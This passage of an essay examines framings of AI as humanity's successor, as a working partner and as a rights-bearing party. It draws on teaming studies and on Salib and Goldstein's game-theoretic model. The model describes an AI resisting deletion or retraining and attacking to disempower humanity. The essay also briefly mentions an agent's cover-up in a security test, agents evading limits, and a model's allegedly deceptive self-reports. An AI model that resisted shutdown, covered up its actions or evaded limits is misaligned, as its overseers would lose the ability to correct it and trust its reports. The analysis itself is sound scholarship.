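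Patel accepts the four empirical premises but questions whether people should welcome the succession. Sutton suggests that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. Patel answers that family ties are not enough, since people who learned that their descendants would be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power. He also argues that dissatisfaction with the present does not justify every change, since a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks intended. Patel would like people to give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with their children without planning their lives in detail.

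Sutton replies that most people already have little say over nuclear weapons or the conduct of states, so they would lose less control than they imagine. But this is also an argument for giving them more say. Sutton adds that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that succession is inevitable, since people could then at most choose how it happens.

Sutton also claims that people will understand the minds they design, whereas they have children without knowing how intelligence works. But Patel describes the new systems as "entities we don't fully understand", and Christiano told reporters that people are not very good at directing the AI they create. Sutton may be describing a science that does not exist yet, in which case his pride in designed intelligence gives no reason to welcome the systems that companies are building now.

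### Children, duty and purpose

Before Sutton, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him calling future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". The comparison makes succession seem familiar, because parents expect their children to outlive and perhaps surpass them. But people who care about their descendants usually want them to enjoy their lives, and the comparison does not show that a machine could, since that would require it to have experiences.

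Dan Faggella thinks that people have a duty to bring about succession. According to Shapiro, Faggella values "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life, and thinks people must create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella has said this species would stand above humans as humans stand above rodents. Shapiro asks who decided that machines would be superior, and by what standard. Even if they were superior, that would not mean they should take over the cosmos, just as an adult's greater abilities do not entitle him to a child's house.

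Davis offers a different reason, based on purpose. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Musk repeated the idea in 2025 but did not say he hoped it was false. Davis argues that being a bootloader could be the meaning of human life, because creating superintelligence would be the most consequential thing people ever did. She says a thing can have a purpose without a designer, as a finch's beak is for cracking nuts.

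But the comparison with the beak fails. Finches have strong beaks because their ancestors' beaks cracked nuts and so helped them survive. No superintelligence helped our ancestors survive, so building one cannot explain in the same way why humans exist. Superintelligence could still be our most important effect, but an important effect isn't always a purpose. For example, a species that caused a mass extinction would not exist in order to cause it.

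Davis anticipates another objection, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but few would accept it as the meaning of their lives. Davis concludes that people want a meaning that is cosmic in scale, personally relevant and morally good. She thinks superintelligence meets the personal requirement because companies train their models on an enormous range of human writing, from great literature to stray internet posts.

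The moral requirement is harder to meet, and Davis treats it as a bet. She argues that if some things truly matter, silicon minds should be able to discover them too, perhaps better than people can, and that if nothing matters, people lose nothing of value when machines replace them.

The bet leaves out the possibility that things matter because someone cares about them. A child's happiness can matter to the child and her parents even if the universe contains no separate fact about its worth, and its loss would then be real. A machine might also discover what is good and have no goal of bringing it about. Davis discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who took a view close to hers as a teenager in 1996. He hoped superintelligence would find out what was morally right, but about nine years later he decided that the universe contained no such purpose. He became known for the example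 of an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its owner told it to make as many as possible. The example shows that great intelligence could serve a worthless goal, though not that this will happen.

### Who gets to decide

In a discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a commenter defending succession agrees that nobody should maximise a single quantity such as intelligence or entropy, but argues that succession need not do so. The commenter imagines an improved forest that could replace some poorer ones, while other forests remain because variety is valuable. This answers the worry that succession would fill the universe with a single thing, such as paperclips, but it also weakens the case for replacing humanity, because valuing variety is a reason to keep people alongside their machines.

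Even a wonderful successor would not automatically have the right to displace anyone. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to happen by force or trickery. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks what part most people's consent would play even under milder proposals, in which people survive but hand over the direction of society to AI. A defender could reply that nobody consents to the next generation either, but ordinary children join a society their parents still live in, and parents who object to their children's plans do not face extinction as a result.

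Kulveit also objects to the timing. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a later humanity might choose a handover after careful reflection. Replacing people now would irreversibly destroy things whose value nobody yet understands. His objection allows for an eventual handover, but those who want one soon would need to explain what they would lose by waiting.

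Kulveit's main subject, however, is why the idea spreads whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet want to see themselves as good. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and have learned to associate technology with progress. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all these tensions because it makes the builders heroes. Kulveit predicts that people will keep recombining older ideas, such as guilt about human cruelty or the widening of moral concern, until they find versions that spread well.

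Commenters on Kulveit's essay object that explaining why people believe in succession does not refute it. One points out that critics could explain belief in AI catastrophe the same way, by the appeal of having a secret and momentous insight. Kulveit replies that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or do anything, and because hardly any philosophers endorse it. He cites no survey for the claim about philosophers, and nobody has tested his hypothesis about how the idea spreads. His account does give AI builders a reason to check a belief that flatters them, but it cannot show that Sutton is wrong about who will gain power. Kulveit argues against succession itself in a separate appendix.

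### Pets, mothers and parents

A superior machine might not replace people, and comparisons for that future differ in what reason, if any, the machine would have to look after people. Davis gives the bleakest one, pointing out that people don't hate the ants whose colonies they destroy to build houses. In her comparison, the stronger party has no reason to care about the weaker, which survives only where it isn't in the way.

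Pets do better, because their owners enjoy them. But the owner chooses which animals to keep, where they live and whether they may breed. People kept as pets by a machine could be comfortable without having any say, and they would be safe only as long as the machine found them appealing, and only in the ways it found appealing.

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer after whom the lectures are named, likened current AI to a cute tiger cub, which is harmless only until it grows up, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He has since compared AI to a mother instead, and a BetaKit headline gives his advice as "we must convince AI that it's our mother". A baby can influence a far stronger adult because its mother cares about it for its own sake. But human mothers inherit much of that care from ancestors whose young needed it to survive. A machine would have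 no such inheritance, so its makers would have to produce the care through training. If Christiano is right that training now teaches models to seek high scores, they would need to train the machine differently.

Describing AI as a parent of humanity implies that it would protect people while giving them more freedom over time, since good parents let children make mistakes and expect them to become independent. The comparison assumes that the machine cares about human freedom as well as welfare, and that people can grow up. Children eventually match their parents, but people might never match a superintelligence that kept improving, and it could then always find a reason to postpone their independence.

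In BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton recommends "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Neither side would need to feel affection for the other, because each would gain from treating the other well. This is plausible while machines need people to build chips and run power stations. Once machines could do that work more cheaply themselves, people would need either something else to offer or enough control to insist on their share.

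## AI as a working partner

Cooperation for mutual benefit, which Sutton recommends for whole societies, can also describe an ordinary job such as drafting a budget or designing a product. In this version of the peer framing, AI counts as a partner because of the part it plays in joint work, whether or not it has feelings, rights or interests of its own, so researchers can test the claim by observing how people and machines perform together.

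### Licklider's division of labour

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect depends on the tree for food, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider wanted people and computers to become just as closely coupled, at a time when computers could only work through problems specified in advance.

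His main evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six experimental results into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they meant. He was the only subject, and said he hoped he wasn't typical.

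Licklider gave the clerical work to the machine. It would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer could suggest a course of action, but it would have a secondary role in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant.

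Since people choose the goals, this partnership is close to the tool framing. Licklider thought it differed from the use of earlier machines, which only extended the human arm or eye, because the computer would help people work out what question to ask. He also distinguished it from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people do whatever engineers have failed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped". Margaryan presents that remark as Licklider's admission about human-machine collaboration, but Licklider was describing systems that he said were not symbiotic.

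Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

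### What a teammate has to do

A machine can be useful and still be a bad teammate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what people need from one another when they work together. Team members must be predictable enough for others to plan around them, and directable, so that others can redirect them when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that allow them to understand each other's signals. These requirements depend on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before dropping out.

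Aircraft automation shows how a machine can do its task well and still be a poor working partner. If ice on the wings makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the system is close to its limit, and then have to take over unprepared.

Directability is the requirement that current agents come closest to meeting. The language-model agents in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), which act as daily assistants, make a plan before carrying it out, and users can correct errors at both stages. Companies can also restrict what an agent does without approval. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary accounts agent that requests missing documents and schedules routine invoices, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs off. Klein and colleagues favoured limits of this kind because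 people can change them without rewriting the software. Such limits fail if the agent can get around them, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

Predictability is harder. Klein and colleagues warned that making an agent more adaptable could make it less predictable, and language models are very adaptable. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) found that the role designers assign to a model can change its outputs and decisions. A doctor who has learned how a model behaves when giving a second opinion may therefore be wrong about how it will behave when giving the first.

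Agents now have much better ways to maintain common ground than they had in 2004. United Nations University's *When Your Teammate Is a Bot* describes MindMeld, an MIT experiment in which AI agents could chat with people, edit their adverts and create images with them in real time. But conversation helps only if what the agent reports is true, and Mythos 5's cover-up in the British security test undermined common ground instead of repairing it. The test shows that an agent can communicate fluently without honouring the Basic Compact, though a single security test cannot show how often agents cover things up in an office.

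In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into an agreement to work together. They imagined that agents might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Current agents understand language far better than that, but people still need to check agents' accounts of their own work, much as they would with a capable new colleague.

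### Whether the pair does better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the paper's results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

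| What the pair is compared with | Which tasks | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of person and AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of person and AI | Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The better of person and AI | Creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The better of person and AI | Those where the person beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of person and AI | Those where the AI beats the person | −0.54 |

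On average, then, people did better with AI than alone, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one research team that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

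The experiments behind these averages differ greatly, and most predate current models. The meta-analysis is also better evidence about taking advice from AI than about the division of work Licklider proposed. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and in most decision tasks both had worked through the whole problem. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but too uncertain to establish a benefit. If the overall pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, taking advice from AI will become a worse arrangement as AI improves, because the person's corrections will do harm on more tasks.

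A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble came closer to ordinary work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side.

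Individuals working with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The AI also did some of what a colleague from another department would do. Without it, technical staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but people who used it produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it.

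Those results support the comparison with a teammate, but the experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the person and the AI did better together than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss on that comparison. *The Cybernetic Teammate* gives some reason to think that people still contributed, since AI mainly improved the ideas and human judgement was still valuable for choosing among them. That moves part of Licklider's boundary, because machines now help to form the hypotheses, though people still judge the results.

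An AI can also affect how people in a team work with each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), team members regarded an AI assistant as an outsider, but it still drew their attention to whatever it mentioned and influenced the words they used, even when it was unhelpful and they trusted it less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite an earlier laboratory study in which the AI outperformed people at the task, but team performance fell because trust and coordination suffered.

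Experiments with economic games have produced conflicting results on whether people cooperate less with a machine. In a large preregistered experiment with two-player games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that trust, fairness and cooperation fell when ChatGPT took over the other player's decision, but not when people were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups and saw only anonymous totals. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one member was labelled "AI". The results may differ because a player in a pair knows exactly which decision the machine made, while a player who sees only a group total does not.

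### What the word "teammate" changes

The public has no settled picture of AI. Among the metaphors in *From tools to thieves*, robots made up 8 percent, libraries 5 percent and genies 4 percent. One person compared AI to "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet", and others to a child that is still learning.

How others present AI can change how people picture it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), videos that presented language models as companions changed which mental capacities viewers thought the models had. A follow-up with 604 people replicated this, though the effects on how much people relied on the models' factual answers were less straightforward.

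Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said AI agents already appeared on a chart of the organisation or its workflow. To isolate the effect of these labels, researchers have to describe the same system or piece of work in different ways.

Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, studied 778 people who worked in real time with a commercial language model. Those introduced to it as a teammate trusted it more and wrote to it more warmly than those introduced to it as a tool.

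*What's in a Name?* (2026) complicates that result. In one experiment, 505 students imagined a new AI joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The teammate label made them attribute more agency and more conscious experience to the AI. In the statistical model, the increase in perceived agency raised the AI's rated usefulness by 0.10, but the label's remaining effect lowered it by 0.27. Calling software a teammate could therefore fail to make it more popular.

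People may also ignore how an AI is labelled. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues randomly assigned 217 people to imagine working with AI as a teammate or as a tool. According to a summary in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, participants did not always see the AI in its assigned role. Those who saw it as a teammate felt more team spirit, but this is a correlation, and people who enjoy working with AI may be more inclined to see it that way. The experiments on trust used different tasks and labels, so they do not closely replicate one another even where their results agree.

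More trust is useful only if the system deserves it, so the effect on how people check its work may matter more. Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. They told each manager that the drafts came from either an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Among the 813 managers they analysed, the stated source had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome.

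The "AI employee" label did have effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. It lowered their combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16 percent. Requests for further review rose from 50 to 72 percent, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. Managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The human label did not have the same effects, so managers weren't simply treating the AI as they would a junior colleague.

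The subgroup result is plausible, because "AI employee" means more where such a role exists. But if the subgroup made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained fewer than 200 people, divided among three conditions. The paper is also a preliminary draft. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers caught 18 percent fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers. It leaves out the null average result and the fact that the effect appeared only in a subgroup, so a manager who reads only the summary would think the effect much more general than the experiment found.

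*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) seems to conflict with the previous finding. In its first study, 302 people considered discrimination in a bank's loan decisions. They took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person (47.81 versus 40.81 on a 100-point scale), a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Someone may take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a person who can share the blame, and still take less when the company calls the AI an employee rather than a tool.

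The evidence on effort is the weakest. Nosratabadi (2026) published data from two experiments with 400 people each in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*. Nosratabadi claims in the title that humanlike framing makes people slack off, but gives no effect size in the accompanying description. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks found in *Generative AI as a Teammate* that AI did not inherently make people put in less effort, and that most used it to extend their own ideas. But they observed only 28 people in seven groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

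### Partners who cannot answer for their work

Margaryan objects to calling any of this collaboration. She draws on critics who argue that collaborators must be of similar status, "capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency, or moral responsibility". If a colleague promises to check the figures and doesn't, they owe the others an explanation. The others can rely on the promise partly because the colleague wants to avoid having to give one. A software agent can produce an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". If nobody can discipline the technology, shifting responsibility to it leaves nobody responsible.

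A defender of the partnership can reply that people coordinate with many things that cannot be held responsible for what they do. A guide dog is predictable and takes direction, and it can stop its owner from walking into traffic. People still regard the two as working together, even though the dog cannot be morally guilty. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, similarly ask for two features that do not require a conscience: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

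The reply works as an account of coordination. Even the Basic Compact, which sounds like a promise, can be written as an engineering requirement that an agent warn others when it cannot do its part. Engineers can test for that without deciding whether the agent means the warning or is owed anything in return. But the guide dog comparison does not cover an AI that drafts a budget for someone else to sign and may be blamed for errors in it. Reliable coordination can also make people less likely to check the work, so the objection is right that a team needs someone who will answer for the result.

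*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, warns against treating trust, performance and accountability as one thing. It notes that logging what an AI produced does not by itself make anyone accountable. Wiles and colleagues suggest that companies pair each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and set review standards that prevent managers from asking others to do checks they should do themselves. The responsible person also needs enough time and information to find the errors, because otherwise the arrangement only determines in advance who will be blamed for them.

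## AI as a party with its own moral or legal standing

Supporters of a stronger version of the peer framing argue that an AI system has, or could one day have, moral standing or legal personhood (the capacity to hold legal rights and duties). This goes further than calling software a teammate, which a company can do without owing the software anything. Supporters give separate arguments for these conclusions, some of which don't require the machine to have a mind.

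### Arguments for moral standing

Floridi holds a graded view of agency that requires no mental states. He and Sanders argue that a system can be a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if experience can change the rules it follows. A trading program that revises its own strategy could meet all three conditions and cause people ruinous losses.

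A moral agent can do wrong, but it is not necessarily a moral patient, which is something that others can wrong. So even if Floridi and Sanders are right that the trading program is a moral agent, deleting it may not wrong it. Fourie also doubts that any current AI qualifies as a moral agent, because he ties moral agency to an agent's inner motives.

One argument for treating some AI systems as moral patients rests on their behaviour. People can't observe anyone else's pain directly, so they infer it from what others do. If a robot behaved in every relevant way like an animal that people already protect, consistency would seem to require protecting the robot too. The argument is weakest when it relies on what chatbots say about themselves, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. It would be stronger for behaviour that nobody trained into the system and that the training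 text doesn't explain.

According to Ning and Ding (2026) in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Gunkel's approach to robot rights considers the relationships a robot forms rather than whether it is conscious. They cite research in which people became attached to social robots within weeks, and say that withdrawing such a robot can cause measurable distress. But the person feels that distress, so it supports a duty to the patient who loves a care robot more clearly than a duty to the robot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that developers decide how human a system seems and often profit from making it seem more human. If attachment were enough for standing, a company could give its product standing by making it more lovable.

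Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give an AI system some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it has interests, much as they take precautions against unlikely fires. This argument doesn't require proof that a machine is conscious, but it leaves open how large the chance must be and what people would owe the system.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that uncertainty about AI welfare makes it a poor basis for law. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain. Scientists disagree about whether consciousness comes from the flow of information, from quantum effects in the brain or from having a body, and some theorists call it an illusion. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would accept burdensome duties to machines, given that they tolerate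 factory farming.

These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they do not refute Sebo and Long. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that wrongly denying protection to AI that can suffer would be a moral catastrophe, which is a reason for precautions. Their criticism is more effective against detailed lists of welfare rights, since nobody knows what would be good for such a system. Their own reason for giving AI rights is to protect people.

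### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it. The company would prefer a system that shares 80 percent of its goals to one that shares 40 percent. A system facing replacement has a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once deleted. If it did resist, the police and the army would support the company.

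Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and an AI attack means permanently disempowering people. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
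| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

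A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it successfully, no court would remain to enforce it and there might be nobody left to bring a case. Threatening to punish the AI would not help either, since it already expects to be deleted.

The result of Salib and Goldstein's payoff table depends on the order of the payoffs, whatever their exact values. The table assumes, without showing, that striking first is the better choice even against a side that would have kept the peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) does not make this assumption. In its game, peace can last if humans trust the AI and the AI expects to gain less from confrontation than from cooperation. If the AI expects to gain at least as much from confrontation, only conflict is stable. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and chose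 the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How trade is supposed to keep the peace

An obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's version, the AI works for people and gets a payoff of 1,500, while people get 3,500. The arrangement is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But it works only because there is 5,000 to divide. If the total were 3,999, no split could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People also give something up by granting the right, so the AI would have reason to fear that they would later withdraw it.

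Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies use to do business. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Contract rights would let it sue if the buyer didn't deliver, and property rights would let it keep the computing time. Tort rights, which allow a victim to sue for wrongful harm, would discourage people from destroying the AI or extorting its earnings. Courts can enforce bargains of this size because both parties and the court would still exist after a breach.

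In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

If AIs have rights, peace between them and humans is stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Rights therefore don't guarantee cooperation, and each side needs some reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI is too weak to threaten anyone, as a sacrifice that shows good faith.

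The calculation also treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, perhaps because something might end the relationship, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000. No number of trades is then worth more than the 5,000 from attacking. Large enough trades would be, but nobody knows how large real ones would be.

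The model also requires that trade have no foreseeable end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Each would expect this of the other and want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first trade.

Human history gives the proposal some support. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve groups of people with similar abilities, and neither group could cheaply replace the other's labour.

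Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show why traders need legal protection. Inquisitors targeted the richest Jewish merchants to seize their wealth, and profited even though stifling trade hurt the country. The model leaves out such conflicts of interest because it has only two players, humanity and AI. An AI company could likewise gain from a shutdown that exposed everyone else to retaliation.

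### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI eventually does every job better than people, the two could still gain from trade because of comparative advantage. For example, suppose Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she does better to pay Betty $300, even though Betty takes twice as long.

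An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its scarce computing power on primes. This trade makes sense for the AI if it is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that its incentive would be to "let humans starve in the dark".

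A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai alignment through comparative advantage* objects that an AI can run more copies of itself, whereas a person has only so many hours. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies need chips and electricity, so even a vast AI has limits at any given moment. But the AI could build more chips, and cheaper computing would reduce what it would pay people for work that saves computing. People might still have a comparative advantage, but at a wage too low to buy food. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a blog post, adds that dealing with people has costs, that they may use valuable inputs less efficiently than AI, and that they can adapt only so fast.

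A more basic difficulty is that comparative advantage explains why an AI would hire people instead of leaving them idle, but not why it would hire them instead of seizing their land and power stations. Salib and Goldstein rely on the destruction war would cause to explain why the AI wouldn't seize them. In their example, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more.

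This arithmetic is less reassuring if the sides are unequal. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would expect to get 76 percent from war and people would expect to get 4 percent. Both would still prefer some peaceful deals, including one that left people with 5 percent.

### Which rights, and who can switch the AI off

Rights could also make AI more dangerous by letting it earn money and use it to gain power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny it the right to copy itself freely or keep its activities private. They would also forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, and fine it heavily for trying. Fines could deter an AI that owns property because it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work.

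*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. This ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It argues that AI systems would have reason to keep to this arrangement because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. However, the arrangement would also protect a system that people had good reason to stop.

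*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI could have rights and still have an off-switch, because the law already balances rights against one another and sets procedures for restricting them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. The law could therefore allow an AI to be paused immediately but require a hearing before it is permanently deleted. Such a rule would give a well-behaved AI less reason to fear people if it trusted the court, but it would not reassure an AI whose goals the court was bound to reject.

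### Personhood as a shield for people

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for AI could let people hide behind machines, a practice Ning and Ding call "responsibility laundering". For example, a company could put a risky business in the name of an AI with almost no money. An injured customer could sue the AI and win, but would collect little or nothing.

A company would find it harder to avoid liability by using the kind of AI that Salib and Goldstein describe, because that AI would pursue its own goals and could have substantial savings. But the law would have to distinguish it from an AI that a company secretly directs, and a company could make that difficult. Requiring the AI to hold enough money or insurance would help compensate people it harms, but would not by itself make the people who profit from it more careful.

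Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. This prevents people from using AI legal persons as a shield against liability, as Bryson and her colleagues fear, but in Salib and Goldstein's model it also leaves AI with nothing to gain from peace with humans. For today's systems, liability shields are a more concrete danger than war with AI, so the bans are reasonable for now. They do not settle whether any machine has interests, which a legislature cannot decide by vote.

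### Categories between thing and person

Ning and Ding consider the categories "tool" and "person" too crude for AI. They would classify a system by how deeply it takes part in computing, the physical world, social life and reasoning.

| Category | Examples | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Factory robot arms, recommendation algorithms, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
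| Socially-Aware Interactors | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care to the people involved, and some protection against arbitrary deactivation |
| Integrated Agents | Future general AI, autonomous city systems | Limited legal personhood with its own set of rights and duties |

Regulators would reassess a system as its role changed, since a cleaning robot can become an old person's main companion without any change to its hardware. The protection against deactivation is for the owner's benefit and does not imply that the robot has feelings. Ning and Ding admit that nobody has validated their combined scores and that manufacturers might design products to stay in a lower category.

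Their scheme has a larger gap, because a system that reasons brilliantly but has no body or social role can remain a Confined Actor, which they describe as an advanced tool. That could include a program capable of disabling a power grid. Giving priority to social ties is useful for classifying companion robots, but it would overlook some of the systems that worry Salib and Goldstein most.

Other proposals separate the parts of personhood. Novelli and colleagues distinguish "legal actors", which can have duties, from full legal persons, which also have rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* similarly treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that people can assemble to settle conflicts among themselves. Salib and Goldstein would object that duties alone cannot deter an AI that has nothing to lose. Their objection matters less if the AI's makers can train it to value obeying the law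 in itself, but that training would already have removed much of the danger Salib and Goldstein describe.

### What developers tell their models they are

Developers have to take some position on these questions when they train a model to talk about itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. It also discusses Claude's wellbeing and expresses the hope that Claude will not suffer unnecessarily. Microsoft's Suleyman criticised this document for its speculation about consciousness.

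David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher known as davidad, prefers Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's, which he sees as training models to be tool-like. He said on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* that when developers train systems to present themselves as mere tools without internal states, "we're actually training them to lie to us". He called GPT-5.2 extremely deceptive in claiming to have no preferences, and he thinks a system that intelligent must have developed opinions that differ from the average person's.

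If a model reliably chooses one task over another, a developer that trains it to say it has no preferences is training it to say something false. The model has preferences in the ordinary sense of choosing consistently, whether or not it feels anything. A model that has learned to misdescribe its own choices may also be harder to check for dangerous aims.

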